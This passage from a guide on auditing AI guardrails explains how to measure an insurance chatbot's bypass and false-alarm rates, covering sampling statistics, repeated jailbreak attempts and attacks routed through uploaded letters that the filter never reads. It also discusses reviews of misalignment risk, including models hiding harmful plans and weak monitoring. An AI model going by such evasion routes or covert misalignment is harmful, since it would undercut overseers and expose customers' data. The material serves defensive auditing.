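The configuration of the insurer's classifier shows that it is on and blocks any request with an attack score above 0.8, but not whether it stops attacks. A small random sample of requests is unlikely to show this either, because only about 100 of the million requests in the March log are attacks. If an auditor picked 25 requests at random, as they might for an ordinary control, the chance of including even one attack would be about 0.25 percent (1 − 0.9999²⁵). A 95 percent chance would require a sample of about 30,000 requests.

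The list of blocked requests doesn't help either, because it omits attacks that got past the classifier. The PCAOB's audit sampling standard, *AS 2315*, warns against sampling from a list that omits the items the auditor is looking for.

The auditor can also search the log for suspicious requests, such as those mentioning a policy number other than the customer's own. One confirmed leak would contradict the history claim, but the search doesn't produce a rate. AICPA's *Audit sampling* (1983), a guide from the American accountants' institute, doesn't count a search for errors in a few items as sampling, because the auditor can't project the result to the rest. To measure how often attacks succeed, the auditor has to supply them. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026), METR found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents by testing it.

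### What to count as a failure

The bypass rate is the share of harmful attempts that get past a guardrail under stated conditions. A request that gets past the insurer's classifier is not yet a leak, because the vendor's model may still refuse it. The auditor could therefore run the same 1,000 attacks twice, once on the assistant as customers use it and once on a copy with the classifier switched off. The results might look like this:

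| Setup | Classifier blocks | Vendor's model refuses | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on | 700 | 290 | 10 |
| Classifier off | none | 980 | 20 |

The head of claims systems could truthfully report that the assistant stops 99 percent of these attacks, but it would be wrong to credit the classifier with that figure. Its bypass rate is 30 percent, and the model would have refused 98 percent of the attacks without it. The classifier usefully halves the number of leaks, but the insurer still relies on the vendor's model to refuse the 300 attacks that bypass the classifier, and the vendor can change that model at any time.

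Published results often leave out this split. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, counted how many refusals came from a filter and how many from the model behind it. They put one text filter in front of two open-weight models and sent 100 harmful prompts in each setup. When the filter blocked a prompt, it returned a fixed sentence, so its refusals were easy to tell from the model's. The filter's share depended on what it could read:

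- It produced none of the refusals when the harmful request arrived in a part of the input that it didn't read.
- It produced 41 to 45 percent when it read the disguised request that the attacker had sent.
- It produced 99 percent when the researchers let it read the plain request behind the disguise, which a filter in real use would never see.

All three setups would look the same in a results table. Zhang and colleagues also found that four published testing programs had no way to record the difference between what the attacker sent and what the attacker wanted. The auditor should therefore ask for the exact text the classifier received in each test.

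Uploaded letters are an input of the first kind, because the insurer's classifier never reads them. The auditor can confirm this by putting both attacks and harmless text in letters. In the study, text filters blocked none of the requests, harmful or harmless, that arrived by a route they didn't read. A filter that read the requests but performed badly would probably have blocked a few.

### How many clean tests are enough

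Suppose that the assistant leaks data in a share *p* of runs. The chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If the auditor wants 95 percent confidence, the question is how high *p* could be and still give a clean result 5 percent of the time. Call that 5 percent α, which is 1 minus the confidence level. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to α gives the upper limit:

*p* = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

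If the true rate were any higher, the tests would have produced at least one leak more than 95 percent of the time.

| Clean tests | Upper limit at 90% confidence | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8.8% | 11.3% |
| 45 | 5.0% | 6.4% |
| 60 | 3.8% | 4.9% |
| 299 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.08% | 0.1% |

Auditors have used this arithmetic for decades. GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) accepts a sample of 45 items with no deviations as support, at 90 percent confidence, for a deviation rate of at most 5 percent. The PCAOB gives 60 items with no deviations as an example for the same limit.

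A 5 percent limit makes more sense for payment approvals than for data leaks. The PCAOB points out that a payment without a recorded approval may still have been proper, so errors in the accounts are usually rarer than deviations from the control. A leak is itself the harm the insurer wants to prevent. With 100 attacks a month, a 5 percent rate would mean about five leaks a month, and a 0.1 percent rate about one every ten months.

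To support the insurer's 1 percent claim at 95 percent confidence, the auditor needs 299 runs without a leak. If one run leaks, the auditor needs a total of 473 runs to support the same limit, and if two leak, 628. The auditor has to choose the number of runs before testing. Adding 174 runs after seeing a leak in the planned 299 gives the assistant a second chance to pass, so the stated confidence is no longer correct. GAO tells its auditors to consult a sampling specialist instead of using the ordinary tables to evaluate an extended sample.

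The formula also helps auditors interpret vendors' results. The Decoder reports that attacks through web pages failed against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. That is a very good result, but if the scenarios were independent, the true success rate for attacks of that kind could still be as high as 2.3 percent at 95 percent confidence.

### Why similar attacks count for less

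Test attacks are rarely independent. Testers often write a limited number of templates and have a program produce variants with different names, dates and wording. If the assistant refuses one variant, it will probably refuse the next, so the second refusal adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians correct for this with a formula, which Ghanem and Al-Bander use to estimate how many independent opinions a group of similar AI auditors provides. If *n* results have a correlation of ρ with one another, they count as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent results. At a correlation of 0.5, 30 variants of a template count as 30 / 15.5, or about 1.94, independent tests. So 100 templates with 30 variants each give 3,000 runs but count as only about 194 independent tests.

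If all 3,000 runs are clean, the upper limit at 95 percent confidence is 1.5 percent, so the insurer can't support its 1 percent claim. Treating the runs as independent would have given a limit of 0.1 percent. The insurer would need about 155 templates to support the claim. Adding variants would hardly help, because at this correlation each template counts as at most two independent tests, however many variants it has.

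The weak point in this calculation is the correlation of 0.5, which an auditor can estimate only when some attacks succeed. If none do, runs with the classifier switched off may give a rough estimate. The most cautious choice is to count each template once, which gives 100 tests and a limit of 3.0 percent.

The insurer's test claim requires 50 runs of each attack because a model's answers vary. If the agreed set contains 60 attacks, 3,000 clean runs are strong evidence about those 60, but they may be worth little more than 60 tests as evidence about other attacks of the same kinds. With 60 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 4.9 percent.

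NIST's *New Report*, a summary of guidance that the US standards agency published in February 2026, makes the same distinction for benchmarks. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The margin of error for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for which questions the test happens to include. When NIST analysed 22 models on three benchmarks, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

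NIST also recommends a statistical model that separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. Two tasks in its data had almost the same average score, about 83 percent. On one, the models answered each question fairly consistently but did much better on some questions than on others. On the other, the questions were more alike in difficulty, but the answers were less consistent. The insurer would want to make the same distinction when it tests its attacks. If 1 percent of runs leak because one template always works, the engineers can look for the cause, but if every template works 1 percent of the time, they have no single flaw to fix.

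An auditor won't find equally direct guidance for guardrails. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft on another part of the subject, and a best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, explicitly excludes tests of safeguards. The idea of generalized accuracy still applies if the attacks are a fair sample of some larger population, but that is a big assumption to make about attackers.

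### When the grader misses a leak

The calculations so far assume that the grader recognises every leak. If it misses a fifth of them, it records only 80 percent of the true rate, so the auditor has to divide the limit by 0.8. The 1.5 percent limit then becomes 1.9 percent, and a limit of 0.1 percent requires 3,744 clean runs instead of 2,995.

More runs can compensate for a known miss rate, but not for a type of leak that the grader never detects. For example, an AI grader that looks for names and addresses may pass an answer that only confirms that a neighbour has made a claim. The PCAOB calls this kind of problem nonsampling risk and warns that an auditor can examine every item and still fail to recognise errors.

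To measure the grader's miss rate, the auditor can mix known leaks into the answers without telling the grader which they are. Using only a few known leaks makes the estimate imprecise. If the grader finds 16 out of 20, its estimated detection rate is 80 percent, but at 95 percent confidence the true rate could be as low as about 60 percent. Dividing the limit by 0.6 would raise it to 2.6 percent.

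Many testers recheck only a guardrail's apparent failures. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), a panel of five AI models rejudged every apparently successful attack, and at least four had to agree that it had succeeded. This catches attacks wrongly counted as successes, but it can only lower the failure count. The insurer's auditor should also have a person regrade a random sample of the apparent refusals to look for failures that the first grading missed.

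A panel of five judges may not provide five independent opinions. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were equivalent to roughly two independent votes. They also want audit reports to state how often the auditor's tools raise false flags, if anyone has measured it, because a grader could catch every leak by labeling everything a leak.

### What persistence does to a low rate

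An attacker who fails can try again. If each try has a 0.1 percent chance of success and the tries are independent, someone who makes 1,000 of them has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). A guardrail whose leak rate per request looks negligible can therefore give little protection against an attacker who automates requests.

Real attempts tend to succeed less often than this formula predicts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on this older model succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38 percent for ten and 99 percent for 100. They were lower probably because some attacks work quickly while others fail however often the attacker repeats them. Still, anyone who saw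 only the 4.7 percent figure would have badly underestimated the risk from an attacker with 100 attempts.

The type of product can matter more than the number of tries. The technology news site VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 in two settings. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack succeeded 17.8 percent of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6 percent without safeguards and 57.1 percent with them. In a restricted programming environment, all 200 attempts failed even without safeguards. An insurer that rents this model for a claims assistant can't rely on either result, because the assistant resembles neither product.

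Vendors may not publish such figures. VentureBeat found that Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 gave attack success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts, while OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gave a single score. Google had published no test of this kind for its Gemini 3 models. The insurer's auditor will probably have to run repeated attacks on the assistant.

The insurer can also limit the number of tries, for example by locking an account after ten blocked requests. If each try independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is only about 1 percent. The lock is ordinary code, so the auditor can test it as easily as the payment limit.

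In the insurer's test of 1,000 attacks, 290 got past the classifier but failed because the vendor's model refused. If the account lock counts only the classifier's blocks, an attacker can keep making such attempts without being locked out. The auditor should send a series of these requests and check whether the account locks.

### Counting the false alarms

When attacks are rare, even a classifier that detects 95 percent of them and wrongly blocks only 1 percent of harmless requests will block mostly harmless requests. In the insurer's month of one million requests, it would catch 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly block about 9,999 of the 999,900 other requests. Fewer than one in a hundred blocked requests would be an attack. Employees who review them would soon expect every one to be harmless, and thousands of customers would get no answer about their claims.

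The insurer might respond by raising the blocking threshold, which lets more attacks through. The auditor therefore has to measure detection and false alarms at the same threshold, the one used for customers. Otherwise the insurer could report the detection rate from a strict setting and the false-alarm rate from a lenient one.

A filter that rarely blocks anything will have a low false-alarm rate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guard models on 1,445 prompts. The LlamaGuard models allowed 97 to 99 percent of the harmless prompts but detected only 4.5 to 21.8 percent of the harmful ones.

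False-alarm rates also depend heavily on which harmless prompts the testers choose:

| Test | Harmless material | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| *GuardrailAgent* (2026) | A general set of harmless prompts | 0.1% to 2.2% for three existing filters |
| *Exstill* (2026) | Prompts that sound harmful but aren't | 17.8% to 29.2% for three public guard models |
| *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) | Safe tasks for an AI system that controls a robot | 2.68% or 18.39% for the same filter, depending on the stage at which it ran |

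The first two papers also present their own filters, so the filters' designers had an interest in the comparison. Still, the range of false-alarm rates is wide enough to show that a rate means little without a description of the prompts. In the robot test, the higher rate came from checks of the robot's detailed plans. The researchers suggest that the verbs in such plans look riskier out of context.

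Insurance customers write many harmless requests that resemble attacks. Someone whose neighbour's tree has fallen on their car may well ask whether the insurer needs the neighbour's policy number. The auditor should write a set of such requests and report how often the guardrail blocks them, separately from the rate for ordinary traffic.

The random log sample that was useless for attacks works well for measuring false alarms, because nearly all requests are harmless. If the auditor runs 3,000 of them through the classifier and it wrongly blocks 30, the estimated false alarm rate is 1 percent, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. The sample must come from all requests the classifier received, because if the log omits blocked requests, the auditor will find no false alarms however many there are.

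False alarm rates far below 1 percent are possible. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that Anthropic built to stop Claude from helping people make weapons of mass destruction. Over a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests for refusal (500 per million), compared with 0.38 percent (3,800 per million) for an earlier system. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the false alarm rate could be lower. The guardrail covers a narrow set of dangerous subjects, though, so its rate doesn't predict how often an insurer's filter will wrongly flag questions about policies.

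### Why public test prompts flatter a filter

An auditor can easily build a large test from the thousands of known attacks available for download, but the classifier's publisher can train on the same attacks. In Young's test, the guard model with the best overall score, Qwen3Guard-8B, was 91.0 percent accurate on public prompts but only 33.8 percent accurate on 145 prompts written for the study. The accuracy of Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell by only 6.5 percentage points between the two sets. An insurer that chose between these models by overall score could easily have picked the one that was much worse on new attacks.

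Young suspects that the public prompts were in the models' training data. That is plausible, but the new prompts also differed in style and may have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure memorisation alone. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and each model was tested on each prompt only once, but neither limitation comes close to explaining a drop of 57 points.

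Two of the ten models sometimes failed in another way, by answering the harmful request instead of classifying it. The insurer's program is designed to receive "allow" or "block" from the classifier, so the auditor should check what it does with any other output. If it treats unexpected output as permission, a harmful request can get through even though the classifier never returned "allow".

New prompts stay useful only while the developers can't see them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that tests models on data hidden from their developers. On a smaller scale, the insurer can have someone outside the product team write the March attacks and hold some back for later audits, so that the engineers can't tune the classifier to those prompts.

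### Attackers who adapt

Even 2,995 tests without a successful attack, using secret, varied and correctly graded prompts, don't establish that attackers will succeed at most 0.1 percent of the time. The formula assumes that future attacks come from the same population as the test attacks. The equivalent assumption is reasonable for payment approvals, where the auditor samples from the actual payments, but attackers choose what to send and can change their approach after every refusal.

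Suppose a customer finds a new way of asking that works half the time and posts it online. In April, most attacks might use it, and the leak rate could rise from below 0.1 percent to nearly 50 percent even if the assistant didn't change. The March calculation would still be correct for the attacks in the March set. Running that set more times would have narrowed the limit further, but it would not have made the April attacks any less likely.

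The auditor therefore also needs a test in which skilled testers see each response, adjust and try again. This test mainly measures effort, such as how long the testers took to succeed for the first time. In one of the largest such tests, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, testers spent about 1,736 hours and made roughly 198,000 attempts on the final version of Anthropic's system. They found one high-risk flaw, meaning an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. It took 30 hours to find, and nobody found an attack that worked on all eight.

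This is strong evidence that the system is hard to break, but weaker evidence that it is better than older versions. Testers had found 13 high-risk flaws in 695,000 attempts on the previous generation. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced three or four. If attempts were independent, testers would find one flaw or none about 12 percent of the time by chance, even if the new system were no better. Anthropic's researchers also changed the rewards and questions between some rounds, and they were testing their own company's product.

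For a system like this, the number of hours an attacker needs is more informative than the share of attempts that fail. Most of the 198,000 attempts were steps in a search, and whoever completes the search can reuse and share the result, so dividing one flaw by 198,000 doesn't give a bypass rate for customers.

The exercise also shows that results depend heavily on who searches for attacks. Participants in the paid testing programme made 569,000 attempts against an intermediate version and found no attack that worked on every question. Expert testers outside the programme then found such attacks, using automated tools and considerable effort. The insurer has less to protect than Anthropic and can't pay for a search on that scale, but it can at least give its testers the classifier's file.

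### When to measure again

A measurement from March also becomes less useful when the insurer changes the classifier. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) measures how a fixed threshold performs, in filters that read a model's internal activity, after a developer updates the model. The paper counts a filter as damaged if its false-alarm rate at least doubles or at least halves. For attacks aimed at one type of harm, it counts the filter as blinded if detection of that type drops by at least 10 percentage points both at the old threshold and after someone resets it.

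The insurer's classifier doesn't use the internals of the vendor's model, but the same limits would suit comparing the original classifier with the compressed version from June.

A drop in false alarms can be a sign that a guardrail has been damaged. If a classifier starts giving every request a lower score, it will block fewer harmless questions at the same threshold, but also fewer attacks. Customers would complain less, and the insurer might mistake that for an improvement until someone ran the attacks again.

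## Weighing the evidence and stating an opinion

By early April the insurer's auditor has a privacy policy, an ISO certificate, two model cards, a bill of materials, the November red-team record, a set of hashes and the graded results of the March tests. These vary a lot in quality, and some conflict. The board still wants to know whether the assistant prevents one customer from seeing another's data.

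### Why ten weak documents don't replace a test

An auditor who counts the documents in the insurer's favour will probably end up too optimistic. It is better to ask how much likelier each piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose 98 percent of insurers with a safe assistant have a policy against disclosing customers' data, and 95 percent of insurers with an unsafe one do too. Finding the policy then multiplies the odds that the assistant is safe by 0.98 / 0.95, or about 1.03. Ten independent documents like this would multiply the odds by about 1.4. The actual increase is probably smaller, because the same compliance team may have written all ten.

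An assistant that leaks in 0.1 percent of runs would complete 299 independent attack runs without a leak about 74 percent of the time, while one that leaks in 2 percent of runs would do so only about 0.24 percent of the time. A clean result therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the better assistant by about 300. Auditors don't normally calculate their opinions this way, and the figures for the policy are invented, but almost any plausible figures would leave a large gap in strength between the two kinds of evidence.

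The auditor weighs the evidence separately for each claim, because strong evidence for one claim may be irrelevant to another. Matching hashes, for example, are not evidence that the classifier stops attacks.

### Conflicts and gaps

Suppose a customer complained in February that the assistant had shown her a stranger's address. In March the testers tried thousands of attacks without causing a leak, so the head of claims systems suggests that she misread something. The auditor can't settle this by giving the tests more weight than the complaint, because both could be accurate. The tests would probably miss a leak that happens once in ten thousand conversations, but it could still have happened to her.

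The auditor looks for the conversation to resolve the conflict, but it took place in the week whose request logs the insurer lost. The surviving database log shows that the assistant opened a second customer's file during her session. That makes her complaint more credible, but it doesn't show what the assistant wrote, and she didn't keep a screenshot, so the auditor can neither confirm nor dismiss the leak.

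A missing record limits the opinion an auditor can give, and ISAE 3000 sets out the forms that opinion can take. If the gap is important but contained, the auditor gives a qualified conclusion, which supports the claim except for the part the gap affects. If the gap could undermine the whole claim, the auditor disclaims, giving no conclusion and explaining why. If the evidence shows that the claim is seriously wrong, the auditor gives an adverse conclusion. The insurer claims that no leak occurred between January and March, but the week with missing records contains the one credible complaint, so the auditor has to disclaim on that claim. A qualified conclusion would suggest that the rest of the quarter matters more than the disputed week.

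### Limited and reasonable assurance

Auditors also have to state how sure they are. Under ISAE 3000, reasonable assurance means that the auditor has done enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. This gives high confidence, though not certainty, and the auditor states the conclusion positively, for example, "In our opinion, the claim is fairly stated." Limited assurance rests on less work and leaves a higher risk of error, and the auditor words the conclusion negatively, for example, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is wrong."

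The weight of the negative form, like that of an empty list of flaws in a red-team report, depends on how thorough the search was. A reader in a hurry may take both sentences as a pass, so an auditor who gives limited assurance should describe the work in enough detail for readers to judge what it would have found.

One report can give reasonable assurance on some claims and limited assurance on others. The insurer's auditor, for example, will be less sure about the vendor's model than about the classifier.

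### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a finer scale for the developers of the most capable models, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At higher levels, the auditor gets more access and time, and takes less of what the company says on trust.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on and off, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps in policy | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
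| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Partial access to the model's internals, test logs, incident records and staff in several departments | Sloppy safety work; favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision | Most concealment; large training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception by several parties together; compromised hardware |
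| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records from all equipment, and inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper describes its cost estimates as very uncertain. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

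METR's (2026) preliminary assessment of how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research illustrates what work near the bottom of the scale is like. METR relied primarily on its knowledge of earlier models and on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It also ran a few tests of its own during ten business days of access to the model. An evaluator can learn a lot from this material, but would probably not notice if the company had left out a worrying result.

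At AAL-2, auditors repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. They base their conclusions mainly on evidence they gathered themselves. The company could still hide something in an area they didn't sample.

In January 2026 the paper described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. AAL-3 requires detailed logs that prove which computations produced which model, and automatic monitoring that would reveal an undisclosed training run. It also requires several accredited auditors, but the paper was still recommending that the field set up an accreditation programme. For AAL-4, auditors would need hardware that certifies what it runs, across the company's whole infrastructure, and would destroy samples of that hardware to look for tampering. Several teams with no shared dependencies would have to check one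 another's work. The paper offered as a guess that AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

Access has improved faster than the rest. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". This is a step towards AAL-3, but a team with such access still can't prove that it has seen every training run.

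The scale's labels can also mislead. The paper calls AAL-1 "limited assurance" but acknowledges that such work wouldn't qualify as an audit under the standards of some other fields, so a reader who sees the label needs to know which scheme the auditor used. An insurer with one chatbot can't spend a million dollars on an audit, but it can still list what the work could not have detected, as the scale does.

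### Agreeing with a conclusion and rejecting its grounds

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how wide the gap can be between a conclusion and the argument for it. The report argued that there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It divided the case into eight claims. The first was that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others were that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

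A model may be safe because it couldn't carry out a harmful plan in secret, because it has no such plan, or because the company would catch it. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk as of July was low. This was METR's best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on safeguards and alignment training, which is meant to give a model the intended aims. The reviewers called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

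METR's best guess is that Anthropic is right to claim the risk is low, but Anthropic's report does not show that its models are aligned. These judgments are compatible, because a true conclusion can have a poor argument behind it. An auditor has to find out which claim the client wants examined, and make sure that readers don't take support for one as support for the other.

The grounds for a conclusion also determine how long it will hold. If a model is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious harm, a more capable successor may not be safe, even if the company trains and monitors it the same way. Anthropic noted as a limitation of its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. Good evidence about the safeguards could have carried over, at least in part, to the next model.

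METR's doubt about Anthropic's methods is probably the most damaging point. If a company's tests would have produced about the same results with a dangerous model, a reassuring result gives an auditor about as little evidence as the insurer's privacy policy. Anthropic also included Claude's review of the assessment, which is a clear case of an audited system's own model checking the work.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so their agreement that the risk was low depends partly on Anthropic's figures. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made minor changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions. Examples missing from the public version of the report led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring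 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

METR was similarly divided on another of Anthropic's arguments, that the risk from AI automating research and development was low. *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the February 2026 report, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its case. METR had much more access for its November review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A company can therefore judge the present danger correctly and still misjudge how close the next one is.

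The extra access led to more redaction. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, which at least showed readers where they had to take its word. Readers could see the unredacted argument in the October review, though it was based on thin evidence, but they couldn't see most of the rich evidence behind the November conclusions.

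### When an opinion expires

METR published its October review on the 20th, but the review covered the models of mid-July. By then Anthropic had written a system card for the newer Mythos 5.1. The review was still useful as an assessment of Anthropic's methods, but a customer would have been wrong to treat it as an assessment of the latest model.

An opinion on an AI system should therefore list its conditions of validity, the facts that have to stay true for the conclusion to hold. *Frontier AI Auditing* would combine three rhythms of work: occasional thorough reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance; extra reviews after a major release or serious incident; and continuous automatic checks of things that change fast, such as the answers a model gives through its API. For the insurer, the conditions could look like this:

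| Event | What it may invalidate | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changes its model, or a statistical test suggests that it did | Every result that depends on the model's answers | All the agreed attacks, and a new baseline |
| The insurer replaces the classifier or moves its threshold | The bypass and false-alarm rates | Attacks and harmless requests at the new setting |
| Someone edits the instructions | How readily the model refuses | The agreed attacks on the assembled assistant |
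| The assistant gets a new tool, such as one that changes a customer's bank details | The list of possible harms, since it can now alter records as well as disclose them | New attacks written for the tool, and probably a new claim |
| The assistant gets a new data source, such as medical reports | What it can leak, and where an attacker can hide instructions | Attacks that arrive through the new source |
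| A leak or a near miss occurs | The assumption that the test attacks resemble real ones | The incident itself, with variants, and a search of the logs for earlier cases |

The insurer may edit its instructions every week, and a full retest each time would require people to grade many answers. It could run a shorter test after each edit, trying each of 60 attacks five times. If the edit raised the leak rate to 2 percent across all the attacks, these 300 runs would have a 99.8 percent chance of revealing it (1 − 0.98³⁰⁰). But if the edit made a single attack succeed one time in five, all five tries of that attack would fail about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the testers would miss the problem. With 50 tries, they would almost never miss it. A short retest can therefore justify withdrawing an opinion early, but the insurer still needs to run the full set at regular intervals.

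The opinion should also have an expiry date, because attackers learn new methods even if the insurer changes nothing. Someone also has to check that the retest triggers work. At the next audit, the auditor can go through the production system's list of changes and look for a retest after each change that required one.

### Who may audit, and who pays

Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in testing frontier models and shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Its argument for giving them deep access is reasonable. Some safety information could help criminals or competitors, so the company can't publish everything, but evaluators who have seen the evidence can tell the public what they concluded and why. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio, an organisation concerned with biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that sells AI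 services.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic couldn't revoke. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

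Gyges is right about METR's lack of authority. Anthropic invited METR and could end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. The charge about independence is harder to judge. METR published a severe verdict on the August report while Anthropic held a veto, and had already rejected the argument in the February report, so its ties to Anthropic have evidently not prevented public criticism. They may still affect which questions the evaluators think to ask, and a reader can't see that in the finished text. METR has said in the past that it did not mean to claim to have audited anyone.

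Payment is a similar problem. METR did the Mythos 5.1 evaluation without pay, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. An unpaid evaluator also needs the company's goodwill to get access next time. In financial auditing, the audited company does pay, and the law compensates with independence rules and a regulator that inspects the auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar regulator for AI audits, along with public disclosure of financial ties, standard terms so that companies can't shop for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. From AAL-3 upwards, it would require someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

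Some people who recommend more auditing would benefit from it. The paper was written partly by staff of UL Solutions, which sells testing and certification, and of the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI risks. Brown, who argues that ISAE 3000 already suffices, runs a firm that audits AI systems. They know the work better than most, and their financial interest doesn't make their arguments wrong, but they are probably optimistic about what audits achieve.

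Cotra (2026), who works at METR but writes in a personal capacity, raises a different objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra thinks it is premature to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" the risk of losing control of AI, because companies' claims about it are too imprecise to verify or disprove and there are no settled methods for measuring it. Cotra would have outsiders investigate open questions as scientists do and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Readers could then form their own views and judge which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. Anthropic's redactions in November show that current practice is far from this.

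I think Cotra is right about catastrophic risk, where an opinion in the style of a financial audit would suggest a precision that doesn't exist. The objection is much weaker for the insurer's audit, because people can check whether an answer contained a neighbour's address, and the insurer and the auditor agreed on a threshold before the tests.

The insurer could use its internal auditors if they didn't help build the assistant and they report to the board instead of the head of claims systems. They know the systems and cost less than an outside firm. An outside auditor's opinion will be more convincing to customers or a regulator, provided the board chooses the firm and the fee doesn't depend on the result.

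### What the law and voluntary commitments require

Few laws require anyone to audit an AI system as a whole. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The law covers companies that build the most advanced models, so it might apply to the insurer's vendor but not to the insurer.

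The federal commitments come sooner but are voluntary. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The hiring deadline is therefore a month before the standards are due, and a company that meets it may not have an audit report for some time afterwards.

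The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems include risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. Lawmakers postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even after the duties apply, an outside auditor will often have no legal role, because the company that makes the system may assess its own compliance for most of the listed uses. The list includes pricing life and health insurance. It probably doesn't include an assistant that tells customers which document is missing, but the insurer's lawyers should check again if the assistant starts helping to decide claims.

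These rules therefore do not require the insurer's audit. Data protection law applies to a leak whether or not anyone has audited the assistant. The new duties may still help the insurer, because a vendor with an outside auditor will have a report that its customers can ask for.

### The insurer's opinion

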